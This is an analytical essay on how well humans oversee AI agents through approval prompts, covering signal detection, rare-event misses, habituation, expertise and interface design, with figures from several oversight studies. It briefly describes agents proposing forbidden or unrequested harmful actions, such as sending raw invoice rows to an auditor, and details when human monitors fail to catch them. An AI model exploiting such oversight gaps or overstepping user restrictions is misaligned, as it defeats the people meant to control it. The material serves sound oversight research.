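Signal detection theory describes how people decide, from imperfect evidence, whether something is present, such as a tumour on a scan. It measures how well a person can tell presence from absence separately from how much evidence they need before saying yes, while a plain accuracy score combines the two.

Suppose a reviewer finds each proposed action suspicious to some degree. The suspicion levels of harmless and bad actions follow bell curves with the same spread, but the average is higher for bad actions. The reviewer rejects every action above some cut-off. Because the curves overlap, a lower cut-off catches more bad actions but also holds up more harmless ones.

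Let *h* be the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects, which is 1 minus the unsafe approval rate, and let *w* again be the wrongful rejection rate. The formulas, which appear in Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), are

sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*w*)

criterion: *c* = −[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*w*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. The criterion is 0 if the cut-off lies halfway between them and positive if the reviewer leans towards approving.

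With the plainest prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers rejected 45% of forbidden proposals and 8.3% of legitimate ones. That gives a sensitivity of about 1.26 and a criterion of about 0.75, so reviewers had trouble telling the proposals apart and also leaned towards approval. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, they would have caught about 74% of the forbidden proposals but wrongly rejected 26% of the legitimate ones. (These figures pool the answers of 20 people, who may have differed a good deal.)

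Experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos produced similar numbers. According to *EduPanel* (2026), they caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings, which works out to a sensitivity of 1.13 and a criterion of 0.72.

A reviewer can wrongly reject more good actions while still catching nearly all the bad ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five AI models check another model's recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The study varied how thoroughly the recommending model claimed to have checked its own work. The reviewing models caught at least 99% of the errors regardless. But as the account of those checks grew more detailed, the most affected model's rate of wrongly rejecting correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. People may react differently.

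The best criterion depends on how common bad proposals are and on what each kind of error costs:

*c* = (1/*d*′) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*K*w/*K*u)]

Here *p* is prevalence, *K*w is the loss from a wrongful rejection and *K*u is the loss from an unsafe approval. The table gives the results for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who treats both errors as equally bad.

| Prevalence | Best criterion | Bad actions caught | Harmless actions rejected |
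|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 1.74 | 23% | 0.3% |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and buttons are the same in every row. If 30 of 1,000 proposals are bad, this reviewer catches 7, lets 23 through and holds up 3 harmless ones. That makes 26 errors, the fewest possible for this reviewer. Keeping the criterion at 0 would let through only 5 bad actions but hold up 154 harmless ones. Approving everything without looking would cause 30 errors, only four more than the minimum of 26.

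The Hick-Hyman law predicts that the reviewer will choose up to 0.18 seconds faster when only 3% of actions are bad, because nearly all the answers are approvals. It doesn't predict that the reviewer will miss most of the bad actions.

Slips change these results very little. If 2% of clicks land on the other button, the reviewer catches 83% of bad actions instead of 84% at the higher prevalence, and 24% instead of 23% at the lower one. The increase at the lower prevalence comes from reviewers who meant to approve a bad action but rejected it by accident.

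Treating both errors as equally bad is unrealistic for many actions, since sending raw invoices to an auditor is worse than delaying an email. If an unsafe approval is ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection, a reviewer using the best criterion at 3% prevalence catches 66% of bad actions and holds up 55 harmless ones per thousand proposals. If better evidence raised the reviewer's sensitivity from 2 to 3, the best criterion for equally bad errors would let them catch almost as many bad actions, 63%, while holding up only 4 harmless ones per thousand proposals.

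### When bad actions are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in visual search, where a person looks for an item such as a weapon in an image of a bag. When they reduced the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also affected.

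*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards answering "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity didn't change reliably. The formula for the best criterion predicts this pattern. The average shift may be too large, because smaller studies reported more extreme results and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

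The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI actions seldom get such feedback, so the shift could be smaller for them. But nothing visibly goes wrong after most approvals, and a reviewer may take that as confirmation even when the approval was a mistake.

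In some tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, they began to include borderline items they had previously left out of it. A reviewer who rarely sees a dangerous command might likewise start rejecting harmless ones. In visual search, however, withholding feedback mostly weakened the usual shift without reversing it.

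People can miss a large share of rare targets even without feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. They practised with feedback and then worked without it, but they knew what share of the images in each block was cancerous. When 10% were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

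A majority vote among seven students made the misses slightly more common. Voting amplifies the more common answer, and for these cells the more common answer was wrong. Adding reviewers who share the same expectations may therefore not help when bad actions are rare. A second officer would have helped in Hawaii because the other officers had heard a part of the message that the officer at the terminal had missed.

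Changing what people practise on seems to help. In a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, Epping and colleagues mixed test images with known answers into the real work. Of the real images, 20% were cancerous, and people missed fewer of those when half of the test images were cancerous than when 20% were. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) also reduced misses by adding trials with known targets and feedback, but the benefit depended on how often the added trials contained the same kind of target. If the same holds for approvals, planting fake deletion requests in a reviewer's queue would do little to help them notice an action that leaks a spreadsheet.

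This evidence all concerns images, and it is less certain that the effect carries over to reviewing an AI system's work. The approval experiments used a far higher proportion of bad proposals than a reviewer would normally see. Bad proposals made up half of the total in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and 7 of the 18 actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Neither study varied this proportion.

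Reading mammograms with computer advice is a closer match, because cancers are rare and the computer makes a suggestion. Patterson and Kunar (2024) explain in *The message matters* that readers miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when the computer is wrong. This is evidence that people rely on the advice, but it doesn't show whether they rely on it more as its errors become rarer.

Reviewers miss many errors even when errors are fairly common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checked patient messages drafted by AI and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Everyday detection rates would be even lower if reviewers miss rare errors more often, as people do with rare targets in visual search. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that more accurate AI can make checking harder because the remaining errors are rarer and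 easier to miss.

### What slow navigation could cost

Time is the one route by which the laws could affect accuracy. If a reviewer has a fixed number of seconds for each decision, every second spent opening tabs is a second not spent on the evidence. A simple model makes the size of the effect visible:

share of bad actions caught = 1 − e^(−(*T* − *n*)/*τ*)

*T* is the total time available, *n* is the time spent on navigation and *τ* is a constant that sets how quickly the reviewer finds problems. If *τ* is 15 seconds, the reviewer catches 63% of bad actions in the first 15 seconds of reading, 63% of the remainder in the next 15, and so on.

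Suppose the reviewer has 30 seconds. If navigation takes 6 seconds, they have 24 seconds left and catch 80% of bad actions. If it takes 15 seconds, they have 15 left and catch 63%. These figures are illustrative because the 15-second constant is an assumption.

A difference of 9 seconds is realistic only if the reviewer looks up several things. In D. P. Miller's menu experiment, picking a word took about 2.6 seconds with two levels of eight options and 6 seconds with six levels of two. Three look-ups would therefore take about 8 seconds with the first menu and 18 with the second. Doubling the width of a button saves only about 0.13 seconds, which in the model adds at most a third of a percentage point to the share of bad actions caught.

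The loss also depends heavily on the constant:

| Time constant | 24 seconds left | 15 seconds left | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 99% | 95% | 4 |
| 15 seconds | 80% | 63% | 17 |
| 60 seconds | 33% | 22% | 11 |

Slow navigation does little harm if problems are obvious. If problems are very hard to find, it also lowers the catch rate by fewer percentage points, but that drop is a third of the much smaller number of problems the reviewer would otherwise catch.

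Some reviewers have a fixed amount of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. So people with a fixed total time can still spend more of it on some items than on others.

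A developer who answers prompts from a coding agent usually has no deadline. With the slower menu, they could take 39 seconds instead of 30 and still catch 80% of bad actions. They could also give up before they reach the evidence, and accuracy would then fall much more than the model predicts.

How long people keep looking also depends on what they expect to find. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account of visual search that includes a "quitting threshold", the time someone will search before deciding that nothing is there. If a reviewer stops reading after 8 seconds because problems are rare, the catch rate in the model falls to 41%, however fast the menus are.

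Stopping a check early can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had one AI model check financial summaries drafted by another. The reviewing model's instructions gave 3 minutes as the time to look up one line and 10 hours as the time lost to an undetected error. Checking a whole draft took nine look-ups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The reviewing model checked more when its instructions gave a higher error rate, but not in the way the theory predicted.

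The model also assumes that more reading always means more detection. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a more formal reason to expect this. In that paper's model, each inspection step adds independent evidence, and sensitivity grows with the square root of the total evidence, while the wrongful rejection rate stays constant. If that rate is 5% and all the evidence comes from reading, a reviewer who catches 80% of bad actions in 24 seconds would catch 63% in 15. The two models' curves have different shapes but give nearly the same answer here.

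Real inspection steps aren't always informative. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that would have exposed them. Someone who checks only that report.csv opens properly will not notice the raw invoice rows, even with another minute. For such a reviewer, the curve levels off well below 100%. If it levels off at 50%, cutting the reading time from 24 to 15 seconds reduces detection from 40% to 32%.

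### Can a delay improve judgement?

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", which deliberately slow people down so that they don't accept an AI system's advice straight away. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

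A later study of cognitive forcing, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had less encouraging results. People wrote answers with help from a language model that sometimes made things up. The fabrications lowered the quality of the answers, and cognitive forcing didn't always offset this.

The evidence from visual search is also mixed. Caruso and colleagues cite work by Rich and others in which forced delays lessened the shift towards answering "nothing there". But Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, including making people respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback worked, and even those increased false alarms.

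Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what causes the misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep giving the same answer can develop a habit of pressing that button too soon. A delay should help with these misses because it gives people time to finish looking. It should help less when they have looked at everything and still consider the evidence too weak, or when they don't know what to look for.

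These findings don't contradict the time-budget model, because reviewers can read the evidence in front of them during a forced pause, whereas they spend the time in a deep menu reading labels. Suppose a reviewer normally reads for 2 seconds before approving. With the 15-second constant, they catch 12% of bad actions. If the interface makes them wait until they have had 10 seconds with the evidence, and they use the time to read, they catch 49%.

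A pause in front of a bare "Are you sure?" would not have this effect. The officer in Hawaii had to get past such a prompt, but it contained nothing that could have changed their mind. In the invoice example, a useful pause would show the reviewer the first rows of report.csv beside the instruction to send only summary totals.

However, an extra 8 seconds per prompt adds about 27 minutes of waiting a day for a reviewer who answers 200 prompts. If 3% of the proposals are bad, the model predicts that the reviewer will catch roughly two more of them a day, or one for about every 12 minutes of added waiting.

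## Does practice make reviewers better or only faster?

Practice makes people faster at choosing a button and clicking it. It improves their judgement of what an agent proposes much less, and in several studies people became less careful as they saw more prompts.

The two laws describe practised people doing tasks that require no subject knowledge. In Hick's experiment, each lamp had the same correct key for more than 8,000 trials. A reviewer who answers 200 prompts a day would get that much practice in about 40 days. But whether a command should be approved can change from one task to the next, and deciding may take knowledge of databases, accounting or law.

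Faster clicking can't save much time either, since choosing and clicking take only about a second. A reviewer whose decision time drops from 16 seconds to 4 must be reading and judging faster, or skipping some of that work.

### Consistent and varied pairings

*Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) explains why some tasks become automatic with practice and others don't. Participants memorised up to four characters, watched 20 frames shown in quick succession with up to four characters in each, and reported whether they had seen any of the memorised ones.

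In some conditions the pairing was consistent, meaning the characters people searched for never appeared among the ones they had to ignore. In others it was varied, so a letter people searched for on one trial could be one to ignore on the next. People did worse as the number of characters went up when the pairings were varied, but the number made almost no difference when they were consistent.

Shiffrin and Schneider tested how this skill develops by having four new participants look for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets detected rose from just over 50% to about 90%, while false alarms fell from about 12% to 3%. After another 600 trials, the researchers swapped the two sets of letters, and detection fell well below its first-day level. Participants needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, compared with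 about 900 the first time.

After about 20,000 practice trials, participants detected both of two targets about 80% of the time. When the researchers swapped letters and digits, that rate fell to about 20%. All the participants had predicted that the swap would make no difference.

Practice with varied pairings can make people respond sooner without making them quicker at comparing the items. *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention* (Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, 1982) describes an experiment by Kristofferson in which each extra memorised item added 36.8 milliseconds to the response during the first five days and 36.0 milliseconds on days 26 to 30. Overall reaction times kept falling during that month. Schneider and his colleagues presume that people were getting faster at the parts of the task that stayed the same.

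An approval contains both kinds of pairing:

| What the reviewer learns | Pairing | Likely effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| To refuse, press this key | Consistent | The key press becomes automatic |
| npm test is harmless in this project | Nearly consistent | The reviewer recognises it at a glance |
| Whether uploading code is safe | Varied, since it depends on the destination | The reviewer still has to check each time |
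| When a prompt appears, press "Yes" | Nearly consistent | The reviewer may answer without reading |

Users approve nearly all permission prompts, so the habit in the last row gives the expected answer almost every time. It could interfere when a prompt calls for "No", much as the participants' training did after the swap. This is an inference from a different kind of task, since Shiffrin and Schneider trained people to notice characters, not to approve requests.

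### One dangerous command in a routine session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether people notice such a prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. The vendor recorded the tester's answer.

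The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, blocked 89% of the same commands (937 of 1,053). Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of them objected, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
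| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If an objection from either the testers or the check had been enough to stop a command, 943 would have been blocked, only six more than by the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Menu breadth and depth can't explain the testers' decline, because the response options didn't grow during a session. Hick's and Fitts's laws therefore predict the same selection time for the first prompt and the fifty-first, or a slightly shorter one for the fifty-first because of practice.

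The cause of the decline is less clear. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing testers who saw it at different points. Testers who click through prompts without reading reach the fiftieth sooner, so they may make up more of the later group. Tiredness could also contribute, as could the rarity of danger, because testers had seen no planted danger up to that point.

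The results also don't show whether testers became worse at recognising danger or readier to approve, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts they refused. Suppose that testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early on, which is the refusal rate for all permission prompts in ordinary use. Their sensitivity would then be about 0.93. If they later refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts, with the same sensitivity, they would catch only 5% of dangerous commands. Greater readiness to approve could therefore explain the whole decline.

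The test conditions probably made people less careful than they would be at work, since testers had little to lose if a command wiped a stranger's test environment. Anthropic also used the results to argue for making auto mode the default in its product. It reports that, among real sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

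### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is the fall in attention to a prompt as a person sees it repeatedly. Researchers have studied it for years in security warnings, which resemble approval prompts in that most people want to get past them.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students on their own Android phones. Each weekday the students chose, installed and ranked three apps from an online store. The researchers secretly ran the store, which displayed a list of permissions before each installation. They told the students to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Everyone had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before starting.

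One group always saw the same warning design. The other group saw a different design each time, drawn from 16 versions, half of them animated. At first, both groups refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the fixed design refused 55% and the group with the changing design refused 76%.

Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so people can habituate even when prompts are infrequent. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after a day or more without warnings.

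Rarity doesn't explain this decline, because 37% of the warnings listed a risky permission. Neither does lack of knowledge, given the quiz. The same four permissions always called for a refusal. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants improved under such consistent conditions, but they heard a tone after every wrong answer, whereas nothing bad happened when the students installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that students may have stopped believing the warnings for this reason, but installing a risky app was equally harmless for the group whose refusals fell much less.

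The same researchers also scanned the brains of 15 people for half an hour a day over five days. Participants looked at images of warnings and rated how severe each one was, while a camera tracked their eyes. On average, their eyes settled on 9.1 places per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell with repetition during a session and partly recovered overnight. Attention declined less for warnings that changed their appearance. An earlier scanner study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

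Paying less attention isn't necessarily a mistake, because a person can recognise a familiar warning and refuse it at a glance. Of the two experiments by Vance and colleagues, the field experiment is therefore more important, because it shows that refusals also fell.

People can quickly stop reading repeated messages. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites a study in which the time people spent on a message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. If those 2 seconds include choosing and clicking, they leave time to read about three words. Vance and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, in which people dismissed the same message many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. That is close to the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, although the tasks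 differed and the match may be a coincidence.

Changing a prompt's appearance is easy, but it only helps people notice the prompt. In the invoice example, a red background wouldn't show the reviewer that report.csv contains raw rows.

Some designs also move the buttons. In a 2007 laboratory experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón randomised the positions of a warning's option buttons, and people ignored the warning less often in risky situations. "Yes" is no longer always in the same place, so people have to look to find it. The design is worse if judged by selection time alone, and it could cause slips among people who press the usual spot before noticing that the buttons have moved.

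### Months of reviewing AI-written code

Some software practitioners in a study by Salerno and colleagues said that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this pattern in public records. They examined 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest tenth.

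An alternative explanation is that the agents' code got better. The data can't rule this out, because Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and the agents received updates during the study. But approval rates tracked the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date, and the typical size of a code change stayed about the same. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

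Not every measure showed reviewers getting faster. The median wait between the submission of a change and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Changes probably spent most of that time in a queue, so the wait is a poor measure of how long anyone looked at the code.

A follow-up weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined about 10,000 comments from the same reviewers and found no steady decline in how varied, specific or actionable they were. Average comment length stayed at about 17.5 words. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were as precise as before. This pattern fits two explanations equally well: reviewers learned which changes need attention, or they skipped more of the work. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many of the approved changes contained faults.

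### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

Users could also be choosing deliberately to approve fewer actions by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

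The rise in interruptions is evidence for this view, since people who had stopped paying attention would not interrupt more. But a turn can contain many actions, and experienced users may have longer turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt set off about five actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. If new and experienced users differ by the same amount, 100 turns would contain 500 actions and 5 interruptions for new users, and 1,200 actions and 9 interruptions for experienced ones. Interruptions per hundred actions would then fall from 1 to 0.75. This is only a rough check, because the report rates people's knowledge of the task, not how long they have used the product.

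People also interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with danger. In the February report, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Some people stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet. People who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, which skews the experienced group toward those who trust it. Both trends are averages, so they don't show that the users who turned off approvals are the same ones who interrupt.

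Experienced users probably check fewer individual actions and steer the work more. Whether this is safer depends on the action. A user who sees an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but can't undo the agent sending report.csv to the auditor. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API are irreversible, so watching and interrupting is suitable for most of them. If approval prompts catch as few dangerous commands as they did in the August experiment, experienced users who turn them off also lose less protection than it seems.

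### Expert and novice reviewers

Long use of an agent is different from knowledge of the subject. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data-analysis task with an agent. Experts broke plans into parts, steered the agent and questioned its output, while novices pasted in its output and accepted it.

In Anthropic's usage data, experts also got better results. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in a success that Anthropic could verify, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. But the model that rated expertise took into account what people asked the agent to check and whether they corrected it, so people who checked the agent's work were more likely to count as experts. The figures also measure how well people direct an agent, not how many harmful actions they catch.

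Experts can err by rejecting good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had never tutored, on teaching decisions where an AI system gave the right advice 80% of the time. The novices tended to follow the system even when it was wrong, while the tutors sometimes rejected good advice. Overall, the novices were more accurate. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises similar findings, including a study in which professional forecasters lost accuracy by discounting an algorithm's advice.

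Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose who reviews an agent's actions, however, because a reviewer who approves everything scores well when bad proposals are rare. An expert who refuses some harmless actions will score lower but may prevent much more damage. None of these comparisons measured how many harmful agent actions experts and novices approved.

Experts don't always act on the problems they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 29% of the planted two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones, yet they rarely changed their own ratings of the teaching videos after seeing the AI system's ratings. A reviewer of agent actions could similarly have doubts about a command and approve it anyway.

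Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long-term use of AI systems weakens the skills people need to oversee them. They describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Practice reinforces these shortcuts because they save time and often work.

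Mitchell and her co-authors add that experts rely too much on AI just outside their own field, for instance when a developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. A single agent session can easily include actions both inside and just outside the reviewer's field. An accountant would probably see at once why the auditor shouldn't get the raw invoice rows, but might approve a command that deletes the folder containing them.

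## Do broad or deep displays of evidence make reviewers less accurate?

A broader display of evidence can make reviewers more accurate, even though it gives them more to read. In an experiment with four approval interfaces, people approved fewer than half as many forbidden proposals with the best display as with the shortest prompt. But reviewers can still overlook a fact on the screen, especially near the end of a list, and may never see one they have to click to open.

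### Four approval interfaces

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had 20 of them use each interface. After two practice trials, each person approved or denied 12 proposals, half of them forbidden, for 960 decisions in all. The agent's tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

The bare prompt gave only a short description of the action. The second interface added the exact details, and the third added the user's restriction and a log of the agent's steps.

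The fourth interface contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the effect of the action. It showed the user's restriction word for word at the top, the agent's earlier steps beside the pending action, and their combined effect just above the buttons. For the invoice request, the text above the buttons showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The interface didn't label this a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the effect with the restriction.

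| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden proposals approved | Legitimate proposals rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion | Comprehension | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 57.1% | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 67.9% | 31.6 |
| Details, restriction and log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 76.7% | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised by effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 81.7% | 43.0 |

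Reviewers got better at telling forbidden proposals from legitimate ones as the displays improved, with sensitivity rising from about 1.3 to 1.8. They also became more willing to refuse, which accounts for much of the drop in unsafe approvals. If sensitivity had risen to 1.77 while the criterion stayed at 0.75, reviewers would still have approved about 45% of forbidden proposals.

Readiness to refuse doesn't seem to explain the whole gain in accuracy, though. Reviewers got 68% right with the bare prompt, 78% with the log and 81% with the organised display. With the bare prompt, even the best cut-off for refusing would have given only about 74%. These estimates are rough. Even if all the decisions were independent, the margin of error on the rise in sensitivity would be about 0.54, slightly more than the rise itself.

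The benefit of organising the facts is less certain than the benefit of providing them. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the organised display lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect. Differences in comprehension and wrongful rejections were also indistinguishable from zero, but the organised display saved about five seconds per decision.

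Wrongful rejections would matter more in ordinary use, where most proposals are harmless. If 3% of proposals were bad and the rates in the table stayed the same, reviewers using the organised display would approve about 9 fewer bad actions per thousand proposals than those using the bare prompt, but would reject 57 more harmless ones.

### Why more to read improved accuracy

The entries in a log give the reviewer reasons to prefer one answer to the other, but they don't add answers to choose from. Hick's law therefore doesn't predict the opposite result, even though a fuller screen gives people more to deal with.

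With the bare prompt, a reviewer of the invoice request knows only that the agent wants to send a report to the auditor. The report could contain summary totals or raw rows, and reading the prompt more carefully doesn't reveal which. The log includes the step where the agent selected the raw rows.

Each answer carried about 0.13 bits of information about the proposal with the bare prompt, 0.24 with the log and 0.30 with the organised display, by Hick's measure. Reviewers learned more from the better displays mostly because they spent longer reading useful evidence. The rate at which they gained information stayed between 0.006 and 0.009 bits per second.

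Compared with the bare prompt, the log reduced unsafe approvals by about one percentage point for each second it added to the median decision time. Participants also rated reviewing with the log as much more demanding.

The experiment can't show which of the added facts mattered most, because the log showed both the user's restriction and the agent's earlier steps, while the bare prompt and the exact details showed neither. Adding the restriction alone, which would take one extra sentence, might have produced part of the improvement.

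### Allowed alone, forbidden in context

Some forbidden actions, which Hossain and colleagues call local violations, are easy to recognise from the request itself. For example, if the user has ruled out a recipient, the reviewer only needs to see the recipient's name. In a cumulative violation, such as the invoice request, every part of the action is permitted, and the reviewer has to connect it with earlier steps to see the problem.

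The connection runs through the history of the file. Hossain and colleagues designed a monitoring program that records what the agent reads and writes. When the agent creates a file, the program gives it the combined ancestry of everything that went into it:

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ancestry(input 2) ∪ …

The symbol ⊇ means "includes at least". When the agent writes raw rows into report.csv, those rows become an ancestor of the file. If the agent then copied report.csv into a second file and attached that one, the second file would have the same ancestor, whatever it was called.

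A legitimate file of totals also comes from raw rows, so tracing a file back to them doesn't prove a violation. The reviewer, or the program, has to know what the agent did with the rows and what the user allowed. Hossain and colleagues tested the program on 80 cumulative violations, and it caught 69. Without the user's restrictions it caught 30, and without its running record of earlier steps it caught 16. Software isn't a model of human judgement, but the test does show that the program needed both kinds of evidence to catch most of the violations.

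The number of steps between the raw data and the pending action is a kind of depth for human reviewers, even when every step is visible on one screen. The table shows how many forbidden proposals reviewers approved. The categories overlap, except for the first two.

| Forbidden proposals | Approved with the log | Approved with the organised display |
|---|---|---|
| Evident from the action itself | 10 of 40 (25%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
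| Dependent on earlier steps | 29 of 80 (36%) | 22 of 80 (28%) |
| In workflows of 12 steps | 20 of 60 (33%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| Dependent on links across several steps | 7 of 30 (23%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

Reviewers missed cumulative violations more often than local ones with both displays, even though the facts they needed were on the screen. The organised display had its largest advantage over the log in 12-step workflows, where reviewers using the log had to piece together the most entries.

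The single statement had no advantage over the log when the violation depended on links across several steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to convey such a chain, and that reviewers may need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. There may also have been less to improve, since people with the log approved these violations less often than cumulative violations in general. With only 30 decisions per display, the true rate could be from about 10% to 42%, so the equal scores are weak evidence for either explanation.

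The organised display also depends on a correct statement of the effect. In a separate test, the monitoring program recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. Reviewers in the experiment saw only correct statements, and nobody has yet tested whether they would notice a wrong one in this interface.

### Three studies of an agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closer to testing this with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. Participants mostly judged an agent's finished answer, which requires similar checking to approving an action beforehand, though the tasks differ.

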